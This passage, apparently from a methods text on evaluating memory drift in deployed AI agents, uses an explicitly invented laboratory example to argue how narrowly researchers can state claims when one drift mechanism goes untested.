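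Researchers who cannot reproduce one mechanism can limit their claim to the mechanisms whose exposure they matched. In the invented example, they could claim that the laboratory reproduced the loss of details over 300 writes and didn't test stale facts beyond day 3. This claim still requires separate probes, or deployed agents whose operators keep every fact current. With only a total drift score, the laboratory's 0.842 is at best a lower bound for deployment after 300 writes, and only if the missing mechanism cannot reduce drift and compression adds none. The nightly consolidation violates the second condition, since the laboratory agent lost 285 entries and the deployed agent lost none.
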